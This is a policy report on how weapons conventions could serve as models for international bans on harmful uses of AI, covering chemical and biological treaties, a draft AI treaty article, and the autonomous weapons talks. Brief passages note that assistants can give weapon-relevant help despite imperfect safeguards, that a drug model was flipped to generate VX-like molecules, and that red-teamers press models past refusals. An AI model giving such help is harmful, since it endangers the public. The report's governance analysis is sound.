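Phosgene is a choking gas that killed many soldiers in the First World War. Chemical companies now use it to make plastics and pesticides, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lists it in Schedule 3.

Suppose a site has two plants, which make 12 and 15 tonnes of phosgene a year. The UK government's *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) explains that the 30-tonne threshold for declarations applies to the whole site. This site makes 27 tonnes, so it has nothing to declare. If the second plant raises its output to 20 tonnes, the total is 32 and the site must make a declaration. Above 200 tonnes, inspectors may visit.

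None of these thresholds affects what counts as a weapon. Someone who holds 5 kilograms of phosgene for an attack has a chemical weapon, even though the reporting threshold is 6,000 times that amount.

Suppose a larger site makes phosgene to produce 1,000 tonnes of polycarbonate, a hard, clear plastic. Based on the chemical formulas, each tonne of plastic takes about 0.39 tonnes of phosgene, so the site needs roughly 390 tonnes and could easily explain making 400. If it made 600, about 200 tonnes would have no stated purpose and would fail the test unless the state could show another permitted use.

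In practice the convention might not reveal that surplus. Companies report Schedule 3 production in broad bands, and one band runs from 200 to 1,000 tonnes, so the declaration is the same for 400 tonnes as for 600. Inspectors can see a Schedule 3 site's records only if the state agrees that this would help. A stock of 200 tonnes of poison gas would be hard to hide from inspectors, but they visit only a sample of sites. For Schedule 2 chemicals, such as the mustard gas precursor thiodiglycol, companies must report actual amounts, and inspectors must specifically check that nobody has diverted the chemicals.

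The purpose test also does little to address accidents. In 1984 a plant in Bhopal, India, that used phosgene to make pesticide leaked another toxic gas and killed thousands of people. If the convention had been in force, the plant would have passed the test before and after the leak, because its owners meant to make pesticide.

### Inspections

*Verification*, which is how parties to the convention check on each other, starts with these declarations. According to UK government guidance for industry (2016), a routine inspection aims to check that a site's declaration is accurate and that its activities match it. The UK government also expects the system to build confidence and deter cheating.

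Inspectors must give at least 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 site and may stay for 96 hours. For a Schedule 3 site, they must give at least 120 hours' notice and have one day, which they spend mainly looking for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW selects Schedule 3 sites at random, with some weight for geography and risk. It may carry out at most 20 inspections a year in one country across Schedule 3 sites and plants making unlisted chemicals combined, or three plus 5% of the declared sites if that is lower. A country with 200 such sites could receive at most 13 of these inspections a year.

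A state would not declare a secret weapons factory, so the convention also provides for *challenge inspections*. Any party can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another party's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse, and may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only if three-quarters of its members (31) vote to do so within 12 hours.

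This power is strong in principle, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years. A state that accused another would be embarrassed if inspectors found nothing, and might face a challenge in return. The power may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

### Adding Novichok to the list

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules did not list any Novichok at the time. The nerve agent still counted as a chemical weapon because the convention's purpose test covers unlisted poisons. But a laboratory that made a Novichok had no duty to report it as a Schedule 1 chemical.

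An ordinary amendment to the convention fails if a single state votes against it, and every state that votes for it must then ratify it. Changing the schedules is easier. After a state proposes a change, the OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it passes. If a party objects, the full conference of parties decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces it, without ratification.

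The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed one set of additions, and Russia proposed another. The conference adopted both by consensus in November 2019, and they entered into force on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. Three of the four new entries cover Novichok-type agents, and the fourth covers a group of toxic carbamates. These were the first additions to the schedules since the convention began.

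The Chemical Weapons Convention bans a purpose in general terms, so its parties could argue over a list for two years while the poison in question remained illegal as a weapon. The EU moved faster against nudification apps, but Article 5 of its AI Act did not cover them until the new ban applied.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972, has a similar purpose test but almost no means of enforcing it. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. It has no schedules, no inspectors and no agency like the OPCW. A party that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

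The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then expanded its weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, to hide much of the work. The wider programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

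Inspections might not have stopped a state so determined to cheat, but they would have made it much harder to maintain a fake pharmaceutical organisation. Obeying the ban would also have prevented the accidental leak, because the laboratory would have had no weapons-grade anthrax to release.

The quantities condition is harder to apply to biology than to chemistry, because bacteria multiply, while a polycarbonate plant uses up its phosgene. A vaccine laboratory may have good reason to keep a small vial of anthrax, but a weapons programme can grow as much as it wants from that vial. States negotiated for years over a verification protocol. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence and commercial secrets at risk.

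### When arms control succeeds

Lamberth and Scharre reviewed past attempts to control weapons and sorted the conditions for success into desirability and feasibility. A ban is desirable to states when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than chemical weapons, but states have widely given up only the chemical ones, because nuclear weapons are uniquely powerful politically. They conclude that arms control generally works best for weapons that are not especially valuable.

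A ban's feasibility depends on whether states can agree on a clear line, keep to it, and verify that others do, and on how many states must take part. In wartime, total bans have held better than rules that allow a weapon in some situations. Partial rules are easier to break by mistake. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain refrained from bombing each other's cities, until German aircraft went off course in August 1940 and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint collapsed.

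Whether countries follow a rule of war has depended more on what the other side does than on the rule's legal status. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which found that when one side broke the laws of war, the other almost always did the same. Treaties helped mainly by making clear what both sides had agreed to.

The landmine treaty has recently come under this kind of pressure. In 2023, Lamberth and Scharre counted it among the absolute bans that had succeeded. Since then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, with withdrawals taking effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. Ukraine, which cannot formally withdraw while it is at war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. These governments had come to think that they needed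 mines, even though mines were as cruel as before. The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a party to leave, on 90 days' notice, if it explains which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

On these criteria, a ban on using AI to build nerve agents looks fairly promising, because few governments would have to give up anything they value and a total ban on the weapon already exists. A ban on AI that selects military targets looks much less promising. Armies expect a large advantage from such AI, and the talks on autonomous weapons have to deal with that. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable but think that states could restrict particular applications. The main obstacles they see are that AI is general-purpose, that it is still developing, and that outsiders cannot easily tell what a piece of software does.

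### What "types and quantities" would mean for a model

Some researchers want AI rules to follow the same logic as weapons law. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) observes that when states review a new weapon under the laws of war, they consider its effects, foreseeable use and context as well as what it is made of. A virus or a piece of code can therefore be a weapon. The paper argues that rules based on computing power may miss AI systems that people have turned into weapons while burdening harmless ones, and that regulators should look at intended use and foreseeable effects instead.

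This is a good argument for using a purpose test as a legal definition, but the test is hard to enforce because each state reviews its own weapons and need not show anyone the results. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues more optimistically that the Chemical Weapons Convention works even where harmful use is hard to tell from legitimate use and production is easy to conceal. But much of the evidence used under the convention comes from physical stocks, and AI models do not leave evidence of that kind.

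Inspectors can infer something about a chemical plant's purpose from quantities, because a peaceful process consumes a known amount. If the plastic a plant makes does not account for all its phosgene, they can ask where the rest went. An AI model is not consumed by use, and a thief can copy it while leaving the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. In this respect a model is more like the vial of anthrax than the tank of phosgene, and it can be copied faster than anthrax can be grown.

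Inspectors could count computing power instead of copies. A government using AI to screen millions of molecules for toxicity might need enough chips to attract attention, but one person asking for help with a synthesis would need hardly any. Lamberth and Scharre point out that, in general, running a trained model takes much less computing power than training it, so limits on computing power work best during training. But developers may not yet have decided what the model is for at that stage, and a limit there is a development control.

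The word "types" is easier to apply to AI. A garden pesticide firm would struggle to explain training a model on nerve agent data and removing its refusals. The convention has a similar rule for munitions, which count as chemical weapons if they are specifically designed to release toxic chemicals. An AI treaty could treat purpose-built attack tools the same way.

A general-purpose assistant, however, is the right type of tool for almost any peaceful purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that such systems can also give detailed instructions for making pathogens and toxins and help correct laboratory errors, and that the safeguards against this have improved but remain imperfect. An inspector who found such an assistant on a chemist's computer could not tell from its presence what the chemist meant to do with it.

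A state can also change software after an inspection, far more quickly than it could rebuild a factory. Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could show inspectors a permitted version and install the forbidden one after they leave. They suggest continuous monitoring, or fixing the permitted code into the hardware, but the monitoring would need further technical advances and governments willing to accept it.

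At least for chemical weapons, much of the ban is already in place. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* points out that the OPCW is responsible for preventing their spread whether or not AI helps to make them, although it is unclear whether the OPCW or an AI regulator should act first on a dangerous model. A new treaty could add little to the prohibition, but it could add duties for the companies that provide the models, which the 1993 convention does not mention.

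Such a treaty might resemble Schedule 1 more than the purpose test. Schedule 1 lists the most dangerous and least useful chemicals, and the convention limits how much of them a state may hold and where it may make them, even for a permitted purpose. The AI equivalent would be a limit on who may hold models with certain capabilities. However, the cap on sarin barely affects industry because sarin has almost no peaceful use, while the most capable AI models are also the ones that businesses and researchers most want to use.

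## How a treaty could define and list forbidden uses of AI

A treaty that forbids a use of AI has to settle six points: whom it binds, which acts it forbids, which AI systems it covers, what purpose or effect makes an act illegal, what a person must have known, and which exceptions apply. Each choice changes who would be breaking the law. Governments could disagree on all six points even though almost every government would agree that nobody should use AI to build a nerve agent.

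### A draft ban

The article below is an illustration and comes from no treaty or official proposal.

> No State Party shall use an AI system to develop, produce or acquire a chemical or biological weapon. Each State Party shall make it a crime for anyone on its territory, and for its nationals anywhere, (a) to use or attempt to use an AI system for that purpose, or (b) to supply an AI system to someone, knowing that they intend to use it for that purpose. "AI system" includes any AI model or product, whatever its size and however its developer trained it. "Chemical or biological weapon" means anything that the conventions of 1993 and 1972 prohibit as such a weapon. This article does not prevent anyone from testing whether an AI system could help to make such weapons, if a national authority has approved the test and the tester keeps dangerous results secure.

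Paragraph 1 of the article binds governments. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, paragraph 2 requires each government to pass a criminal law that applies to people and companies. The article forbids using, trying to use or supplying a system, but not building or owning a model, so it is a use-based control.

The article covers AI of every size because some of the most relevant tools are far below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations. Covering only models above that threshold would spare small firms but miss these tools. In 2022, researchers at an American drug company reported that they had altered a model that normally avoided toxic molecules so that it generated them instead. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX, though the researchers did not synthesize any of them.

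The draft borrows its definition of a weapon from the two conventions, including their purpose test, so a germ kept for vaccine research is not a weapon. The ban covers users only if they have the forbidden purpose themselves, and suppliers only if they know that someone else has it.

Making these weapons is already a crime in most countries, with or without AI. Baker points out that human rights law and the laws of war already constrain some uses of AI, and that naming particular uses would make those constraints more detailed. The detail this draft adds is mostly about when the crime begins and who supplies the AI. In many legal systems, someone who has only typed questions into a chatbot is not yet guilty of attempting to make a weapon. Under the draft, asking those questions is a crime if the person has the forbidden purpose. The draft also covers anyone who knowingly provides the AI.

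### Four cases

A laboratory trying to design a better flu vaccine uses an AI model to predict which mutations would help the virus escape existing vaccines. The same predictions could help someone make a more dangerous virus. The laboratory's work is legal because its purpose is peaceful, so it doesn't need an exception.

A company has a safety tester check whether its new model gives real help with making nerve agents. The tester asks for a synthesis route, keeps pushing when the model refuses, and grades the answers. The requests look the same as a poisoner's, but paragraph 2 does not apply because the tester's purpose is to find out what the model can do.

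Paragraph 4 is meant to reassure testers, but because it protects approved tests, a court might conclude that unapproved ones are illegal. An academic who tests a model without approval would then be at risk, as the drug company's researchers might have been. Dropping the need for approval would protect them, but it would also let poisoners claim they were only testing.

In the third case, a developer publishes the weights of a capable model for anyone to download. A year later, a militant group uses the model to help make a toxin. The group breaks the ban, but the developer does not, because it knew nothing of the group's plan. Like a firm that sells laboratory glassware, the developer knew only that somebody might misuse its product one day.

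Finally, a man asks a chatbot how to make sarin for an attack, gets a refusal, and gives up. He arguably used an AI system for the forbidden purpose as soon as he sent the question, and the word "attempt" removes any doubt. A novelist who sent the same question while researching a plot would be innocent. To tell them apart, a prosecutor would probably need evidence outside the conversation, such as chemical purchases or messages to friends.

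### Changing the wording

Small edits to the draft change these results.

| Change to the draft | Vaccine laboratory | Safety tester | Open developer | Refused user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Legal | Legal if approved, otherwise uncertain | Legal unless it knows of a plan | Illegal |
| Delete paragraph 2, leaving duties only for governments | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |
| Delete "or attempt to use" | Legal | Legal if approved, otherwise uncertain | Legal unless it knows of a plan | Uncertain |
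| Ban using AI to get information that would help to make a weapon, whatever the purpose | Probably illegal | Legal if approved, otherwise illegal | Legal unless it knows of such a use | Illegal, and so is the novelist's question |
| Extend 2(b) to suppliers who ignore a serious risk | Legal | Legal if approved, otherwise uncertain | Illegal if its own tests revealed the danger | Illegal |
| Replace the article with a ban on deploying AI that facilitates such weapons | May lose its model | Legal before deployment | Illegal, whatever it knew | Legal |

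Violations of a ban based on effect are easier to prove than violations of one based on purpose, because a court can look at what the model produced without determining why somebody asked for it. But a ban based on effect would also cover a vaccine laboratory's work, so the drafters would need exceptions for medicine, farming, toxicology, teaching and probably other fields. Much of the work would then go into deciding who qualifies.

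Covering suppliers who ignore a serious risk matters most for developers of open models. If a developer's tests showed that its model could guide a novice through making a toxin, and it published the weights anyway, it would break the law. A developer that never ran the tests would be legally safer, so the treaty would also need to require testing to avoid discouraging it. The EU's ban on nudification tools mostly avoids this problem because it depends on whether the output was reasonably foreseeable and whether the provider had adequate safeguards. That standard is hard to apply to open models because people can remove the safeguards after downloading a model. A regulator might decide that no safeguard is adequate and that nobody may publish such a model.

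The ban on deployment in the last row comes from the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. The campaign gives the ban as an example of a *red line*, an absolute limit on what people may use AI for or on what AI may be able to do. It classes this one as a limit on the behaviour of AI systems. The ban does not depend on anyone's purpose or knowledge. Read literally, it could prevent the vaccine laboratory from using the flu model but not apply to the would-be poisoner.

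IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, places the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a red line. They could use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Under a criminal ban on uses, the state has to prove, usually after the fact, that a particular person broke the rule. The scientists' approach could stop a dangerous model before anyone misuses it, but it would also block a useful model whose developer could not prove it was safe.

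### Human control of nuclear launch

The United States and China, though rivals, have already accepted one narrow rule on the use of AI. According to the White House, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima in November 2024.

This was a political statement, so neither government is legally bound by it, and it included no way to check compliance. It covers all AI and has no exceptions, but it doesn't define "human control". A president who has ten minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation is in control in one sense, but may have little chance to question it.

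The decision to launch also comes late in a longer process. Satellites and radars detect a possible attack, analysts judge whether it is real, staff prepare options, the leader decides, and a communications network carries the order. The pledge covers only the leader's decision, so a government could have AI analyze the warnings and prepare the options without breaking the pledge.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged to be false. If an AI system made the same mistake today and the officer trusted it, a human could still make the final decision, but would be responding to an attack that was not happening.

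The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists a broader rule against delegating "nuclear launch authority, or critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, and says the United States and China have already agreed to it. The Lima statement supports that claim only for nuclear launch.

The UN General Assembly has taken up the broader subject of AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. It adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Such resolutions are recommendations and do not bind states.

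No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a research institute in Singapore. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that both countries also opposed it in committee that November. RSIS still thinks the resolution has given states an important platform for further talks.

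The wording on AI was probably only part of the reason nuclear powers opposed the UN General Assembly resolution, so their opposition is weak evidence that they would accept a narrow rule and reject a broad one. The resolution began by reaffirming that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees that nobody will use them, which nuclear-armed states have obvious reasons to dislike. American policy had also changed under a new president. In 2024, only North Korea and Russia voted against a general resolution on military AI in committee, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. A year later, the United States opposed that resolution too, although it still passed by 166 votes to 5.

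### Three ways to write the list

A treaty would probably ban more than one harmful use of AI, and its drafters would have to decide how to list them. Suppose that, two years after the treaty takes effect, criminals start using AI to imitate air traffic controllers' voices and give pilots false instructions, which nobody had thought of during the negotiations.

Under a *closed list*, like the one in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the treaty does not cover the new attack until the parties add it. People can easily see what such a list forbids, and governments know exactly what they are giving up, but the list is hard to update. Under the default rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. After a few rounds of amendments, one state might have agreed to six bans and its neighbour to nine, and a company working in both countries would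 have to keep track of the difference.

A *purpose test with illustrative schedules* would work more like the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty might forbid any use of AI for the purpose of killing or seriously injuring civilians, and annex a list of examples that carry extra duties to report or allow inspections. The attack on pilots would be illegal from the first day even if it was not yet listed, as Novichok agents were before 2020, and the parties could add it to the schedule later by a simpler procedure.

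The chemical purpose test is reasonably precise because it applies to toxic chemicals, which chemists can identify. A general rule against "harmful purposes" would not be tied to anything so identifiable, and a government could use it to prosecute critics whose posts it considered harmful to public order. A purpose test also misses practices that people object to even when the purpose is respectable. For example, a city that scans every face on its streets to catch thieves has a lawful aim, so a ban would have to name the practice itself.

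The drafters could also write *tiers with conditions*, forbidding some uses and allowing others with safeguards. CITES, the 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, works this way. It bans almost all commercial trade in species on its first list and requires export permits for species on its second. The parties can add a species or move it between the two lists by a two-thirds vote. The change takes effect after 90 days for every party except those that enter a reservation. Iceland, Japan and Norway have used reservations to keep trading in the meat of certain whales.

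A tiered AI treaty could ban AI from deciding on a nuclear launch and allow it to analyse early-warning data only if human analysts checked each alarm against a separate sensor. It could address the fake controllers by putting conditions on the sale of voice-imitation software. The conditions could also address carelessness, which the other two designs mostly do not cover. But somebody would have to write the conditions, issue permits and check compliance. Two-thirds of the parties could adopt new conditions, but these would not bind states that opted out.

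A treaty could combine these designs. A purpose test seems best for attacks meant to kill many people, because a new method is as bad as an old one and few governments would defend the aim. A closed list is probably safer for surveillance and other practices that some states value, because each state can see which uses it is agreeing to ban. Tiers make sense for uses that states want to keep but fear could go wrong, if those states are willing to fund the supervision.

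### What twenty jurisdictions already ban

Negotiators often start from rules that several countries already have. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in nineteen countries and the European Union. They chose places, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom, that write AI rules but host no developer of the most advanced models. They read the original texts of laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills, and found 101 that deal with general-purpose AI.

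They found 127 prohibitions in them and sorted these by target: 90 were on uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. A *use* prohibition forbids a particular application, whatever the system can do. A *capability* prohibition forbids a system from being able to do something, whatever anyone uses it for. An *outcome* prohibition forbids a harmful result, regardless of design or intent.

About half of the prohibitions on uses are in binding law, compared with a fifth of those on capabilities. Schwab and colleagues see this preference for prohibiting uses as a drawback, because regulators can test for a capability before release but can act against a use only after someone has misbehaved. More than half of the 127 prohibitions also don't specify how to detect a breach.

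The prohibitions differ in wording as well as in their targets. Most of the EU's and Brazil's use "shall not" to forbid an act. Those in Japan and Taiwan mainly list steps that people must take, so someone who takes them has complied even if the harm still happens. Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates rely on "should", which creates no real duty.

Even where several jurisdictions fear the same thing, they have little common wording for a treaty to copy. Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control over AI:

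- Emirati ethics documents reject systems that could autonomously hurt or deceive people;
- an assessment framework in New South Wales asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch;
- India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions;
- the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models commits developers not to proceed in certain circumstances.

No two of the 127 prohibitions share a threshold or a trigger, and none defines a level of capability at which it takes effect.

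In the EU, Brazil, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, almost all the bans on subjects raised in the international debate on red lines concern manipulation, children's safety or human rights. Only one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none concerns offensive cyber capability. Schwab and colleagues explain that bans are most common where domestic law already offered a way to impose them, such as criminal law or online safety rules.

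They conclude that national practice could provide very little basis for an international agreement on the gravest dangers. That is right about rules written for AI, but they left out general laws that do not mention AI. Most of the countries they studied belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges them to punish anyone who makes a chemical weapon with any tool, and hacking is a crime almost everywhere. Negotiators would therefore have plenty of existing law to draw on for weapons, some for cyberattacks, and much less for loss of control, which no older body of law covers.

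Schwab and colleagues also picked the jurisdictions deliberately and warn against generalising from them. The sample excludes the United States and China, where companies build most of the leading models. It also excludes all rules on defence and national security, which might contain some of the missing prohibitions on weapons and cyberattacks. The figures describe the rules as of 30 July 2026 and include non-binding guidance and unpassed bills as well as laws in force. Each relevant section of a document counts as one entry, so a jurisdiction that spreads its rules over many sections appears more active.

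### Red lines by the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began in September 2025. More than 300 prominent people support it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to put them into effect with robust enforcement.

The campaign has held six workshops in five countries and reports that the same six subjects came up every time:

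- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- mass manipulation;
- children's safety.

This shows that participants share certain worries, but it is weak evidence that states could agree on a treaty. The campaign ran the workshops itself, and people who agree that weapons are a concern can still disagree about whether to punish the open developer. The campaign endorses no specific red lines and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

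Schwab and colleagues report that only 43% of the 127 existing prohibitions fall within the six subjects. One member of the team works for The Future Society, which helps to run the campaign. Eight of the EU's bans fall outside the six subjects, including those on scraping facial images and on sorting people by biometric data to infer their political opinions. The campaign gives mass surveillance and social scoring as examples, but neither is one of the six subjects. Many existing bans therefore concern familiar practices, while the campaign gives more weight to dangers that could be much larger but have produced few cases so far.

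By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted. The campaign's suggested timetable was more modest than its main demand. It hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February and define more at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, either the UN General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. A binding treaty would have come later.

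Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked governments in September to agree on red lines and set up independent verification. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that later that month the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and possibly an international oversight body. Mandatory testing is closer to a control on development than to a list of forbidden uses.

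In November, UN talks on autonomous weapons, one of the campaign's six subjects, ended without a firm commitment, as Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. A few days later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to establish AI safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). His request in effect moves the target to late 2027.

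That same week, a General Assembly committee approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia drafted the text, that North Korea and Belarus were among the co-sponsors, and that it leaves out military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI, and that the United States and the European Union objected to it. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

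## How states agree on a ban: the autonomous weapons talks

Since 2014, governments have been discussing whether to ban weapons that find and attack targets without a human operator. These talks are the longest-running attempt at an international ban on a use of AI. Governments have agreed on a set of draft elements but have not adopted a binding rule.

### A convention with five protocols

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. All of its restrictions on weapons are in five protocols, which cover weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. A state must accept at least two protocols when it joins and can decline the others, so a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

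The parties adopt protocols by consensus, so in practice any one of them can block a text, even one it would be free not to join. A government may have good reason to do so, because a new protocol could change how courts and allies read the older law and make the weapon more embarrassing to use or sell. The parties adopted their latest protocol in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. Løvold writes for Lex International, which supports a treaty.

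Some supporters of a treaty defend the CCW as the place to negotiate it. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned against moving them outside the CCW because it includes states with very different security interests. India valued the presence of the major military powers in the CCW. Both statements appear in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

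According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, an expert group has led the work since 2017. In 2023 the parties asked this group to write "elements" of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The expert group is officially called the GGE on LAWS, where LAWS stands for lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group's December 2025 working draft, *Rolling text*, describes such a system as a weapon that can find, choose and attack a target "without intervention by a human operator". A system still counts if an operator set the target's characteristics beforehand, or if it only destroys equipment.

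According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said in September 2026 that the group understood the definition in the final version to depend on what a system can do. The group had decided against defining systems by their purpose or primary function. Such a definition would have let a manufacturer sell an attack drone as a surveillance drone with an extra feature.

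The chair also distinguished between targets that people choose and targets that the machine selects. If officers choose a particular column of tanks and send a missile to destroy it, the missile seems to fall outside the definition. If they send it to destroy any tank it finds in a valley, it falls inside, because the system selects which tanks to attack.

Falling inside the definition does not make a weapon illegal. The definition is about capability, but most of the draft's rules are about use.

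### Forbid some systems, restrict the rest

The December draft has two parts. The first would prohibit using any autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with the laws of war. It would also prohibit using one if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as those laws require. States could not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply, though they could acquire or keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

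The second part would restrict all the other systems. Commanders would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the draft suggests how to provide it:

- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
- prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during the operation;
- make sure that people can switch it off in time, or that it can disable itself.

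An army could probably justify sending a drone over an empty stretch of front line for two hours, programmed to attack at most three armoured vehicles. It would be much harder to justify letting the same drone search for targets over a city for a week.

The first part adds little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks on civilians. The second part contains most of the new content. Its limits, together with the draft's advice on testing and training, could reduce accidents as well as deliberate abuse, much as the EU AI Act's conditions on high-risk systems are meant to.

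In August, the ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, proposed going further. Its proposal would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and allow the rest to attack only military objectives "by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a target only when soldiers use it, which is harder for a machine to judge.

The ICRC and many governments want "meaningful human control". Turkey accepted the September wording on control only on the understanding that it creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct control at every phase. Russia agrees that human control is important but thinks each state should decide what form it takes. A general who approves every strike and a general who only approves the software could both claim to be in control, so a treaty that left "meaningful human control" undefined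 would restrict very little.

### The September draft

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), citing The Washington Post, reports that American and Russian diplomats removed several requirements during about 15 hours of closed talks. The draft had required that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", that users consider ethics, and that humans verify targets identified by AI before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations. Neither government answered the Post's questions.

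Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down". Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed several omissions, including limits on a system's ability to change its own mission and reviews of modified weapons. The United States said the group had lacked time to agree on such reviews, and praised its progress on the definition and on human judgement.

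The report did keep the definition, the two-part structure and a requirement for human control and judgement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it "not the ceiling" but "the floor" (Future of Life Institute, *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. The seven countries specified no prohibitions and planned to build on the September report (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee at the November Review Conference, then proposed a slower version that would finish in 2028.

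On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW to start negotiating. Russia, the United States, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained. The resolution asked for "an instrument" without saying it must be binding, so support for a treaty is lower than the vote suggests. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper from August, counts just over 70 states that were ready to negotiate binding rules, 66 of them parties to the CCW.

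The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The parties worked informally all week. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposed mandate changed:

| Time | Proposed task for 2027–2028 |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol |
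| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" and "protocol" remain, but with weaker alternatives beside them |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
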